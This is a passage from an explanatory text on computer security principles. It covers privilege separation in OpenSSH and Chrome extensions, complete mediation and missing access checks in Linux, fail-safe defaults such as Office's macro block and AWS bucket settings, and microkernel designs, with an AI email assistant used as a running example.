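A similar flaw was found in the unprivileged child, where the same kind of badly timed interruption could occur. Solar Designer (2024), a pseudonymous security researcher, discovered it while reviewing Qualys's work and announced it in the message *CVE-2024-6387*. Damien Miller pointed out that it affected only Red Hat's versions of OpenSSH and others that used Red Hat's modification. According to the public record, CIRCL's *CVE-2024-6409* (2024), an attacker could at worst run code as an unprivileged user. The two flaws are close to an experiment on the value of the split, because the same type of mistake gave an attacker control of the whole machine when it was in the monitor, but only of a process with hardly any access when it was in the child.

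In the original design, the monitor and the child were two copies of the same program, so the monitor contained a large amount of code that it never used and that an intruder might find a way to run. Miller suggested separate programs in 2007. He announced the start of this work in *Splitting sshd* (Miller, 2024) on 17 May 2024, about six weeks before the flaw became public. His eventual goal was to put all the privileged code in a different program from the unprivileged code.

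The release that fixed the flaw also included the first stage of this restructuring. According to the release notes from OpenSSH (2024), a small program now waits for connections and starts a separate program for each session. The small program no longer has to handle the login protocol, the rules by which client and server communicate. The developers also removed the option to turn privilege separation off. But the session program still included both the monitor and the child, so this stage alone would not limit the damage from an error in the monitor.

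In April 2025 the developers moved the login code into a third program. According to OpenSSH's notes, the code exposed to strangers now has a memory layout entirely separate from that of the rest of the connection. In 2026 the developers reduced the exposed code a little further. The server now checks whether it accepts a type of key before it interprets the key. The developers say this prevents strangers from reaching some of the code that interprets keys.

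### What happened when every developer had to split

Security specialists designed OpenSSH's split. In 2009 Google introduced a system that applied the same idea to Chrome extensions written by people without such training. Extensions are small programs that add features to the browser, such as blocking advertisements. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, by Carlini, Felt and Wagner, reported in 2012 how well the system worked.

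Chrome required developers to divide each extension into two kinds of component. *Content scripts* read and change web pages but have almost no other privileges. The *core* holds the extension's permissions, such as access to bookmarks or particular websites, which the developer has to list in advance. A mechanism called *isolated worlds* keeps a content script's data separate from the page's own scripts, so a malicious page cannot tamper with it.

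Carlini and colleagues reviewed the 50 most popular extensions and 50 chosen at random. They tested each one, read its source code, and built attacks to confirm the flaws they found. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions. In 27 extensions, a flaw in the core gave an attacker full control. The three protections varied widely in how well they worked.

| Protection | Purpose | Result |
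|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stop a malicious page from taking over a content script | Only 3 of 100 extensions had a flaw in a content script |
| Privilege separation | Stop a hijacked content script from using the core's permissions | Would work fully in 38 of 61 extensions (62%) |
| Permissions | Limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked core | Kept 15 of 27 vulnerable extensions from exposing every website |

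The evidence on privilege separation is mostly hypothetical, because isolation worked so well that only two extensions had a content script in which an attacker could run arbitrary code. In both, the attacker could also make the core fetch data from other websites, so the split was only partly effective. To get a larger sample, Carlini and colleagues examined what an attacker could do after taking over the content script in each of the 61 extensions whose content scripts had no such flaws. In 19, the attacker could use some of the core's permissions, and in 4, all of them.

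The developers of these 23 extensions had undone the split themselves, some deliberately and some by accident. The core of the ad blocker AdBlock accepted messages that named a function to run. The developer intended these messages to name only functions from a fixed set, but a content script could also name the function that runs any code it is given. Like OpenSSH's monitor, the core had a list of requests, but it did not enforce the list.

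The split was also in the wrong place to stop most of the real attacks. Of the 50 flaws in cores, 44 came from scripts or data that the core itself fetched over an unencrypted connection. Anyone on the same public wireless network could replace these with malicious ones without compromising a content script. Another five came from details such as a page's title, which the browser passed directly to the core.

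Permissions were more useful, because without them every hijacked core would have had all the browser's privileges. With them, 12 of the 27 vulnerable extensions still exposed every website the user visited, 8 exposed private data such as the browsing history or pages on a few important sites, 3 exposed only minor privileges, and 4 exposed none. The vulnerable extensions asked for slightly fewer permissions than the others, though the difference could have been chance. Carlini and colleagues had expected the opposite, that careless programmers would also request too many permissions.

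### How common over-privilege is

These figures show what the extensions were permitted to do, not whether they had more privileges than their tasks required (*over-privilege*). Of the 27 vulnerable extensions, 19 could read the browsing history and 12 could access every unencrypted website. Some of them needed this access. An advertising blocker, for example, cannot do its job if it can access only a few websites. Least privilege gives little protection in such cases, because the task requires broad access.

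Measuring over-privilege requires knowing which privileges a program needs. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues used automated testing to find which permission each function of the Android system required, then compared the functions that 940 apps used with the permissions those apps requested. About a third of the apps requested at least one permission they did not need. Most of these requested only a few extra permissions, and the researchers attributed much of the problem to poor documentation, which left developers guessing.

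The best-known figures on unused permissions in cloud computing accounts come from companies that sell tools for managing permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks* found that people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they had been granted. This probably overstates the problem, because some unused permissions are still needed. An engineer may need the right to restore a database only once in five years, but an intruder who takes over her account gets that right immediately.

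The Android and cloud figures cannot be compared directly, since the first measures which privileges are needed and the second measures which are used. Both still fit the reasoning behind fail-safe defaults, which is that people complain when they have too little access but not when they have too much. Administrators can reduce privileges by recording which ones people use and withdrawing the rest, provided people can quickly get one back in an emergency.

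### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein thought this effort was largely misplaced. He had written qmail, a mail server with an unusually good security record. His retrospective, *Some Thoughts on Security After Ten Years of qmail 1.0* (2007), lists minimising privilege among the distractions from the real work, which was to write fewer bugs, write less code, and reduce the amount of *trusted* code, meaning code that can violate the user's security requirements.

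Bernstein argued that taking away privileges may limit the damage from a security hole but almost never closes the hole. A mail sorter that cannot open any other file can still, if an intruder controls it, alter or lose every message that passes through it, so its owner has to trust it as much as before. Bernstein contrasted this with confining a program so strictly that an attacker gains nothing by taking it over. If a program that converts pictures can only read one picture and write another, an attacker who takes it over with a malicious picture controls only the output, which he could have chosen anyway. Bernstein admitted that he had not confined any part of qmail this way, so a bug anywhere in it could have been a security hole. He credited qmail's security record to its having very few bugs.

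Some of the evidence from OpenSSH and Chrome supports him. Miller's team replaced the complicated code that checked digital signatures with a much simpler version, which by Miller's account spared OpenSSH seven published flaws. They also postponed compression until after login, which removed about 6,000 lines from the code that strangers could reach and spared OpenSSH another flaw. Carlini and colleagues estimated that two bans on unsafe programming practices would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores. Permissions prevented none of those flaws and only made some less harmful. However, one of the bans would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions until their developers adapted them.

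But nobody can count on removing every bug. OpenSSH's developers audited their code repeatedly and still missed most of the critical flaws that Miller listed. The timer flaw came back 14 years after it was fixed because somebody removed one line. Several extension developers fixed the flaws that Carlini and colleagues reported, then introduced new ones. Bernstein's success is hard to generalise from because he wrote qmail alone, was exceptionally careful and kept the program small.

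The benefits of the two approaches also multiply, because boundaries reduce the expected loss by the same proportion whether takeovers are common or rare. A team with a fixed budget still has to choose between them. Bernstein's criticism applies most strongly to a component like the mail sorter, which needs access to almost everything of value.

It is much weaker for OpenSSH, where the split itself reduced the amount of trusted code. Before the split, an error in any of about 26,000 lines could give a stranger control of the whole machine. Afterwards, only an error in about 8,400 lines could do so directly. The child process that runs before login comes close to Bernstein's ideal, since an intruder who takes it over gains little more than the ability to send requests to the monitor. His methods are therefore most needed in the monitor's code for handling those requests.

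## Complete mediation: checking every access

An access matrix restricts a program only if something consults it whenever the program uses a file, a device or another program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a mechanism that does this, called the *reference monitor*. The US Air Force had commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Until then it had mostly guarded its machines against outsiders and cleared every user for the most secret information on the system. This approach would fail if some users had a low clearance or none, because any of them might write a program to take over the operating system.

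Anderson's panel set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it for every access.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Under the second requirement, any program that runs with the checks suspended becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Anderson applied this to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse completely. Several attempts to break into it had succeeded, so it was not tamper-proof either.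 Anderson wrote that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

### One request from start to finish

Since 2003, Linux has included a general framework for access checks called *Linux Security Modules*. It places calls to a checking function, known as *hooks*, at many points in the kernel, and each administrator chooses a module that contains the rules. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, show the code for a simple request, which is to move to a different position in an open file. If the email assistant's mail sorter made this request, the kernel would handle it as follows:

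1. The mail sorter gives the kernel the number of the open file. The kernel keeps its own record of which process is asking, so the sorter cannot claim to be another program.
2. The kernel looks up the number and finds the file.
3. The hook passes the file to the security module. The module looks for a rule that lets this program perform this operation on this file, such as "the mail sorter may use files labelled as mail".
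4. If the answer is yes, the kernel moves to the new position. If it is no, the kernel returns an error and never reaches the code that would carry out the request.

A kernel can check requests at the entrance, where they all arrive, or next to the code that carries them out. Entrance checks are easy to keep track of, but the kernel may then act on a different object from the one it checked. Linux places its checks, called hooks, further inside. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) considers this both faster and safer. But any function in the kernel might use a protected object, so it is hard to tell whether every route to that object has a hook.

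### How mediation becomes incomplete

The simplest failure is a route with no check. Edwards and colleagues found one in the Linux code that changes which user groups a program belongs to. Linux kept an older version of this request for programs that used shorter, 16-bit group numbers. Most older requests of this kind convert the numbers and then call the current version, which has a hook. This one changed the groups itself and had no hook. The standard programming library no longer offered the request, so the researchers had to write a program in assembly language to demonstrate the error.

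Newer software has the same problem. GCVE's public list *CWE-862 Missing Authorization* contains 18,957 flaws of this type, including one from August 2026 in Weblate, a website for translating software. Some of Weblate's news feeds skipped the permission checks that the rest of the site applied, so people without access to a project could read details of its private change history.

Permission can also change after a program opens a file, so Linux can check it again at every request to read the file. But a program can also have the file *mapped* into its memory, then read it like any other part of memory without making further requests. Both 2002 studies found that a program could go on reading a mapped file after losing permission. The developers left these reads unchecked and decided that people should not allow mapping for files that need a check at every read.

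Sometimes the check is sound, but the object changes before the kernel uses it. Zhang and colleagues found this flaw in the code for locking a file, which keeps other programs from using it at the same time. The kernel looked up the file by its number and checked it, but then passed on only the number, so a later function had to look up the file again. If another part of the same program reassigned the number between the two lookups, the kernel would check one file and lock another. Some login programs lock a file that every user can read, so an attacker might have been able to interfere with logins. Linux without the new framework did not have this flaw, because its own check came after the second lookup.

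Information can even leave without any forbidden access, through what engineers call a *covert channel*. Smith compares this to two poorly shielded audio cables, where a loud signal in one leaks into the other. Two programs that share a processor can communicate in a similar way. One alternates between working hard and doing nothing, and the other detects this by timing its own work. Neither opens a file it shouldn't, so the monitor doesn't block them.

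### Searching Linux for missing checks

Edwards and colleagues looked for missing checks in a running version of Linux that included an early form of the framework. They modified the compiler so that the kernel recorded its checks and its accesses to important objects, such as files and processes. Without a list of which accesses needed which checks, they assumed that most hooks were in the right place and looked for inconsistencies, such as a setting that one request could change only after a check and another could change without one.

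This method uncovered the missing check on user groups and the problem with mapped files. It also exposed gaps in the protection of two settings that control how the kernel notifies a program about activity on a file. The developers fixed all of these except the problem with mapped files.

Such tests cover only the code that runs, and one of the benchmarks ran only about 20% of the kernel's code, so the same three researchers also analysed the source code without running it. They labelled each protected object "unchecked" until it passed a hook. The program CQUAL then reported every route by which an unchecked object could reach a function that required a checked one.

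CQUAL reported 524 such routes in four parts of the kernel. Most were false alarms, many of them from functions that only prepare an object for use or count how many programs are using it. Excluding these functions left 126 routes. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated an attack on only one of the errors, the file-locking flaw. Tests on a running system would probably have missed it, because ordinary programs do not swap one file for another at that moment.

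Twenty years later, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, searched a much larger version of Linux, with nearly 16 million lines of code. Their program, PeX, finds functions that usually come after a permission check, then looks for routes that reach those functions without it. The improved version of PeX produced 1,879 groups of warnings, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They reported 45 errors to the kernel's developers, who confirmed 17 and declined to fix 9 others because they did not think anyone could exploit them. Some of the 45 were redundant checks rather than gaps.

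One confirmed error affected the kernel's random number generator, which encryption software relies on. It let a program interfere with the generator's store of randomness without the administrator privilege normally required.

The developers disagreed about another case, in which a program could read a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) by a route that required administrator privilege but lacked the usual hook. Some thought the privilege was sufficient. Zhou and colleagues wanted the hook as well, because the framework is supposed to limit the damage even when an intruder takes over a program with administrator privileges.

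A check also achieves little if the privilege it requires is too broad. Linux divides the administrator's power into 38 separate privileges, but 451 of the 1,167 checks for them require the same one. A program given this privilege for a single task can therefore pass hundreds of unrelated checks.

None of these studies measures what proportion of the necessary checks are missing. Edwards and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both inferred the rules from existing checks, so they could easily miss an operation left unchecked on every route. But the studies show that expert developers leave gaps and that a kernel of this size is far from meeting Anderson's third requirement.

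### Missing checks on the web

Web developers usually have to write new access checks for each application. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a list from a software security non-profit, puts *broken access control* first. This category covers both missing checks and checks that apply the wrong rule. The list draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the category's 40 weaknesses.

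The 3.73% figure may be the average rate for a single weakness, because OWASP collected the data separately for each one. In that case, the share of applications with at least one of the 40 weaknesses would be higher. The ranking also depends on how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and how much harm it does, so broken access control is not necessarily the most common problem even though it ranks first. Cryptographic failures had a slightly higher rate, 3.80%, but ranked fourth.

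The data probably also miss many access-control flaws. OWASP acknowledges that they largely reflect what the industry can test automatically, and access rules are hard to test that way. *ABSENTIA* (2026) explains that a tool can look for SQL injection the same way in every application, because the unsafe pattern depends only on the programming language and its libraries. Whether a customer may open a particular invoice, however, depends on the rules of that business. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), applications seldom come with these rules written down, so some tools try to infer them from the code. The paper's review of the research concludes that methods for detecting such flaws are fairly mature, but few researchers have studied automatic repair.

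Published records of software flaws also suggest that missing checks are common. Missing authorisation came fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which draws on 39,080 records, up from ninth the year before. *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) describes a change in how MITRE classifies the records, which may account for some of the rise. The US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used included none of the missing-authorisation flaws, but it did include 11 cases of missing authentication, in which the software fails to establish who the user is before carrying out an important function.

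### A failure beneath the software

Anderson's reference monitor depends on hardware that works properly. He thought this a minor concern, because hardware faults in large shared systems had seldom affected security. But in January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that came from a standard method of making processors faster, not from processors breaking down.

A modern processor sometimes starts on the instructions that will probably come next before a check has finished. If it should not have run them, it discards their results, but the instructions still leave traces in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can time memory accesses to learn what is in the cache, and from that infer what the discarded instructions read.

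In Meltdown, the processor checked whether a program was allowed to read the kernel's memory and correctly refused. But on the affected processors, later instructions could use the forbidden data before the refusal took effect. Spectre exploited checks in the victim's own software. For example, a program might check that a requested item is within a list before reading it. If the processor wrongly predicted that the check would succeed, it could read beyond the end of the list before correcting the error.

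In both cases, reviewers could have read every line of the software without finding a missing check. Even a mathematical proof about a kernel's code usually takes the processor's behaviour as given. The attacks let an attacker read data but not change it, so limits on what a program could alter still held unless the attacker read a password or key that gave further access. Because all the programs on a machine rely on the same processor, one flaw could weaken several boundaries at once.

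Operating system developers addressed Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from each program's memory map while the program ran. This left almost no secret data for the processor to read before the check. Spectre had no single fix, and browser makers responded partly by separating websites from one another more strictly.

### The cost of checking everything

The fix for Meltdown slowed requests to the kernel, so it most affected programs that make many of them. How much any check slows a program depends heavily on how often it runs. Suppose a check in software takes a tenth of a microsecond. A program that makes 100,000 requests a second would spend 1% of its time on checks. But if the same check ran at every memory access, a program that reads memory a billion times a second would need 100 seconds of checking for each second of work. For this reason, Anderson thought that software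 could do the checking for a system that only answered queries, but that a general-purpose computer would need hardware support. A much slower check would add relatively little delay to an AI agent that makes one tool call every few seconds.

In return, Anderson forecast that his plan would reduce the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by perhaps 20 to 40%. The Air Force would no longer need separate computers for different levels of secrecy, or have to clear every user to the highest level.

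A system can save time by storing the results of checks, but Saltzer and Schroeder required it to update those results whenever someone's authority changes. This is harder across a network, where the message that withdraws a permission may arrive late or not at all. One compromise is to let each permission expire. If permissions last ten minutes, a dismissed employee can keep using the system for up to ten minutes, but the server that grants them only has to check each user six times an hour.

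Deciding on the rules and finding the gaps may be a greater burden than the computing time. Zhou and colleagues had to examine about 42 groups of warnings for every error they reported. Putting the checks in one small component would reduce this work, but modern networks have moved away from this design, which is why Smith judged that complete mediation had not thrived.

Smith's example of such a decision is whether an email carries a hidden virus, which a reference monitor cannot determine. The monitor decides whether a certain program may perform a certain operation on a certain object. It can look that up in a table, but no table can show whether a message's contents are harmful. For example, a monitor can block the mail sorter's access to its owner's tax returns, but it cannot determine whether an invoice in her inbox is genuine.

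## Fail-safe defaults: refusing what was not expressly allowed

Under fail-safe defaults, a reference monitor refuses any request that no rule mentions. Designers should have to justify giving a program access to an object, rather than denying it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

The main argument for this default is that users soon complain about a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken permission can go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to the protection mechanism's internal workings as well as to the rules that users see. In code, this can mean setting the answer to "no" at the start and changing it to "yes" only after the check succeeds, so that the answer is still "no" if the check crashes halfway.

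### A thousand operations and five mistakes

Suppose a system offers 1,000 operations and a program needs 50 of them. The administrator can list either the 50 permitted operations or the 950 forbidden ones. Assume she forgets five entries whichever list she writes.

If she lists the permitted operations, the program can perform 45 operations and fails at five tasks. Its users complain, and she adds the missing entries. If she lists the forbidden operations instead, the program can perform 55. Everything works, so nobody complains, and the program can still perform the five extra operations.

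| | List of permitted operations | List of forbidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in a correct list | 50 | 950 |
| She forgets five entries | Program lacks 5 operations it needs | Program has 5 it does not need |
| Users complain and she corrects the list | No errors left | The same 5 remain |
| She forgets one entry in ten | Program lacks 5 it needs | Program has 95 it does not need |
| An update adds 100 operations, 2 of them needed | Program lacks 2 it needs | Program has 98 it does not need |

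Assuming five mistakes in both cases favors the list of forbidden operations, because it is 19 times as long as the list of allowed ones. Five omissions are 10% of the short list but about 0.5% of the long one. The last row matters most for unanticipated flaws, because the administrator wrote her list before the new operations existed.

The advantage holds only for omissions. If she permits five operations that the program doesn't need, it gains those privileges and again nobody complains. Complaints can also come too late. If she forgets to permit the operation that restores a backup, she may not find out until the disk fails.

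### Blocking macros from the internet

Software companies sometimes change a default for all their customers at once, which comes close to an experiment. The best-documented case involves *macros*, small programs stored inside Office documents, which criminals used for years to spread malicious software by email.

Office already kept macros off by default, but users could turn them on with one click on a button marked "Enable Content". In 2022 Microsoft removed that button for files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, a user who trusts such a file must now open its properties and tick a box marked "Unblock". The change affected only Windows, and general release began on 27 July 2022.

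Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns using VBA, the main macro language, in the first month and just over 21 in the last. But this period ended before the block's general release, so the figures cannot show that the block itself worked. Proofpoint attributes the fall to criminals responding to Microsoft's announcements. A few large groups can also change such counts considerably.

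IBM (2024) has better-timed evidence. It saw 93% less spam with malicious VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March. Both companies sell security services, so they have a reason to emphasise new threats but less reason to exaggerate the decline of an old one.

Attackers moved to other routes. Over the same months, Proofpoint saw a rise of nearly 175% in campaigns using Windows shortcuts or *container files*, such as disk images, which hold other files. Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside, so the new block did not apply to the document. This was a failure of complete mediation, since the check relied on a label that some files never received.

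IBM found that disk images had also become rare by 2023. Several groups then sent attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, until Microsoft blocked dangerous files embedded in them. Others used web links, PDFs or an Office flaw for which a patch had been available since 2017. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that no single reliable technique replaced macros.

More recently, attackers have persuaded people to run the malicious command themselves. In *ClickFix* attacks, they use a fake error message or job application to get the user to copy a command and paste it into Windows. Microsoft (2025) reported that attackers got in this way in 47% of the attacks that its Defender Experts service had notified customers about over the previous year. Microsoft (2026) still describes such deception as effective.

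The new default therefore nearly closed one route and forced attackers to spend effort on others. None of these figures counts victims, so they don't show how much harm the new default prevented. It also didn't reduce users' privileges, and a macro and a pasted command both normally run with those privileges.

### Keeping cloud storage private

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, stores customers' files in *buckets*. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets had always been private by default, but customers could open them to the public, and some did so by mistake. Since April 2023, AWS has rejected any attempt to make a new bucket public unless the customer first turns off a separate setting that blocks public access.

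Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the share of buckets that were effectively public barely changed in a year, going from 1.5% to 1.48%, even though the share covered by a block rose from 73% to 79%. On Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, the share of public storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6%. Datadog thinks blocking became more common on Azure probably because Microsoft began to block public access on storage accounts created after November 2023. Datadog sells cloud monitoring and drew its data from its own customers, who may be more careful than most.

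The AWS result is weak evidence against the new default. Datadog published its earlier figure in November 2023, seven months after the change, so the comparison misses any immediate effect. The default applied only to new buckets, and many public buckets are public on purpose. According to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* (2025), 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage held sensitive data.

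These figures show no sign that the change drove attackers elsewhere, because they already had another way in. Datadog found that most cloud incidents began with stolen passwords or access keys, and blocking public access does not stop someone with a valid key. Software flaws have since become a more common starting point. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with one.

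Datadog's 2024 data on a different AWS setting show more clearly how much defaults matter. The setting requires a safer method that makes it harder for an intruder to steal a rented server's credentials. Only 32% of servers enforced it, although 70% had used only the safer method for two weeks and could have enforced it without breaking anything. AWS had recently begun to turn the setting on by default for some new servers. It was enforced on 42% of servers started in the previous two weeks, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

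Insecure defaults persist in the same way. When a customer sets up an AI service on Azure, Microsoft automatically creates long-lived access keys. According to Datadog's 2026 data, 97% of organisations keep this default, while only 17% use such keys on Bedrock, AWS's equivalent service. The Azure figure counts organisations that have the keys, whether or not they use them, so the real gap may be smaller.

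### The firewall in Windows XP

Windows XP came with a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted network connections, but at first it was off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread between computers through incoming connections that the firewall would have blocked. A year later, an update called Service Pack 2 turned the firewall on by default.

This is the hardest of the three experiments to interpret, because the same update also added memory protection, restricted the service that Blaster had attacked and made the browser safer. A later fall in infections could therefore have several causes. Much of the data on infections also came from Microsoft, which wanted its customers to install the update. On any computer that kept the default settings, the firewall did close the route that Blaster had used. It did not inspect the web pages and attachments that users opened, and attackers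 came to rely on those instead.

### When refusing does harm

Sometimes the check breaks, for example because the server that holds the rules is down. A system that then refuses every request *fails closed*, and one that lets requests through *fails open*. Failing closed protects secrets but can stop legitimate work, and Saltzer and Schroeder counted stopping legitimate work as a breach of security too.

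Refusing by default can remove one protection and give users a reason to turn off another, as happened with the Firefox browser in May 2019. Firefox accepts an extension only if it carries a valid digital signature from Mozilla, the browser's developer. When a certificate needed to verify these signatures expired, Firefox switched off nearly all its users' extensions. Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for people who need to hide their identity, lost NoScript, an extension that blocks potentially dangerous scripts on web pages. The Tor Project, which develops Tor Browser, told users who needed NoScript that they could temporarily turn off the signature check.

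Designers can choose by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the chance that a request is illegitimate, D the damage from permitting an illegitimate request, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better when

pD > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + D).

Suppose the service that checks the email assistant's payments is down. A fraudulent payment would cost £2,000, and paying a genuine invoice late would cost £20. The threshold is 20/2,020, so the assistant should stop making payments if the chance that a request is fraudulent is above about 1%. If a doctor needs an unconscious patient's allergy records, the patient may die if the system refuses, so it should open them even if the chance that the request is illegitimate is fairly high.

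The right value of p is its value while the check is broken, which may be far higher than usual. If a system fails open, an attacker can get in by crashing the check and then making the request. If it fails closed, the same crash stops everyone's work, which may be the attacker's goal. A spare copy of the checking service helps in both cases, as long as one fault can't disable both copies.

Designers can also make different choices for different operations. Smith's emergency exit blocks entry but not escape, and it has an alarm. Similarly, an emergency override for medical records can open them at once and notify someone who will review the access later.

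### How exceptions wear a default down

Strict defaults also meet resistance when every part of the system works. In July 2022, Microsoft withdrew its default block on Office macros from the web before the general release. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) quotes Microsoft as saying the decision was "based on feedback". Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* (2022) reports that Microsoft called the withdrawal temporary and announced on 20 July that the block would resume. Microsoft had meanwhile improved its instructions for customers, including those who kept files with macros on shared drives.

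Those instructions describe many exceptions. An administrator can exempt a folder, a website or every macro signed by a particular publisher, and a user can unblock a single file. Office checks for most of these exceptions first and applies the new default only if none of them fits. Macros that a user had enabled in a document before the change continue to run. Some exceptions allow much more than is needed to run the macros. Microsoft warns that marking a website as trusted gives it extra permissions that have nothing to do with Office.

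Broad exceptions can cancel the advantage of refusing by default. Suppose the administrator with the list of 50 permitted operations answers each of the five complaints by allowing a group of 20 operations, of which the program needs only one. She has then allowed 5 × 19 = 95 operations that the program does not need, as many as if she had listed the forbidden operations instead and forgotten a tenth of them.

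An AWS server has no access to a customer's other cloud resources until somebody grants it. Yet Datadog found in 2024 that 17.6% of these servers had excessive access to data, such as permission to read every bucket in the account. Denying access by default still seems to help. On Google Cloud, where many servers received broad permissions automatically, 33% had sensitive permissions through that default alone. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and both had fallen since the year before.

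Old permissions also pile up because nobody has a reason to complain about them. In 2024, 60% of the AWS user accounts that Datadog examined had an active access key more than a year old, and over half of those accounts had credentials unused for at least 90 days. The share of accounts with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, according to the 2026 edition of Datadog's study. Better defaults for new resources don't affect these keys. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) also reported that the use of blocks on public storage was levelling off.

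Giving every exception an expiry date makes the asymmetry useful again, because anyone who still needs a lapsed permission will ask for it, and if nobody asks, it stays revoked. Some organisations already do this for the automated systems that install their software. Among Datadog's customers who run such systems on AWS through GitHub Actions, the share using only short-lived credentials rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026. But renewals have to be rare enough for someone to consider each one, because people who receive too many requests may start approving them all.

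## Small trusted cores and isolated components

Refusing access by default does little good if the code that enforces the refusal is flawed. A sandbox on Linux depends on the entire Linux kernel, which had about 26 million lines of code in 2018. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated that the kernel contained about 13,000 bugs, assuming an optimistic rate of one per 2,000 lines. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would contain five bugs.

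Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles lower q, the chance that a boundary fails, in the formula for expected loss. Economy of mechanism keeps the trusted code small enough to check. Least common mechanism suggests removing from it services that many programs share but that don't need power over all of them. Open design lets outsiders inspect the code that remains.

### Moving services out of the kernel

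Linux, Windows and macOS are *monolithic* operating systems. Their kernels include the file system, the network software and the *device drivers*, which operate hardware such as keyboards and screens. All this code runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it can bypass any check. A flaw in the driver for a wireless mouse can therefore give an intruder control of every program on the machine.

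A *microkernel* contains only the code that has to run in privileged mode, such as code for dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Everything else runs as ordinary programs called *servers*. Suppose the email assistant's mail sorter needs to read a stored message. On Linux, it makes one request and the kernel handles every step. On a microkernel, the sorter sends a message to the file server, which sends another to the disk driver. The microkernel delivers these messages and checks that each program is allowed to contact the next. An intruder who takes over the file server can tamper with files, but cannot read other programs' memory or use the network.

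The extra messages in a microkernel take time. A call to a server requires four switches into or out of privileged mode and two between programs, while a call in a monolithic kernel requires only two mode switches. Early microkernels were slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on an operating system built around one. In the 1990s a faster family called L4 cut the time for a message and its reply to 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond on modern hardware. L4 kernels also stayed small, growing from about 6,000 lines of code to 9,000 in twenty years.

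The seL4 kernel, which belongs to this family, comes without a file system, network software or drivers. Gernot Heiser, who helped create it, therefore calls it "the assembly language of OSes" in Heiser (2026), *seL4*. Most of its successful users have worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of Heiser's university. Newer systems such as LionsOS, from the same university, supply the missing parts. The LionsOS driver for one network device has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver. LionsOS is meant for machines with a fixed purpose, which probably explains part of the difference.

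### How 115 Linux flaws would fare on a microkernel

To measure the benefit of this structure, Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux flaws rated critical in the public record in late 2017. They imagined each flaw in the corresponding part of a hypothetical operating system that had all of Linux's features but was built from separate servers on seL4.

They then asked what an attacker could do to an imaginary application that had no bugs of its own and needed the network, file storage and the display. Two authors rated each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little documentation to rate, so the table shows results for the other 112.

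| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because of the structure alone | 33 | 29% | A flaw in a driver that the application doesn't use |
| None, if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% | An error in managing memory, which the kernel must do itself |
| Attacker can only interrupt a service | 19 | 17% | A takeover of the network software |
| Attacker can read or alter data | 43 | 38% | Control of the graphics processor |
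| No improvement | 5 | 4% | A touchscreen driver that can overwrite the start-up software |

Biggs and colleagues concluded that the structure alone would eliminate 29% of the flaws, and that a verified kernel would raise this to 40%. They also found that 96% would no longer be critical, but this figure is the least informative because a flaw stopped counting as critical once the attacker had less than full control of the system, even if he could still steal or change the application's data. In *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a summary of the study on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser explained that most flaws in the 38% group gave control of the graphics processor, which an attacker could use to trick someone into typing a password.

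The 96% figure also depends on the kernel being verified. Only verification rules out 12 of the flaws, and in an unverified kernel these could still give an attacker full control, which would lower the figure to 85%. Heiser notes that people have found critical flaws in three commercial unverified microkernels.

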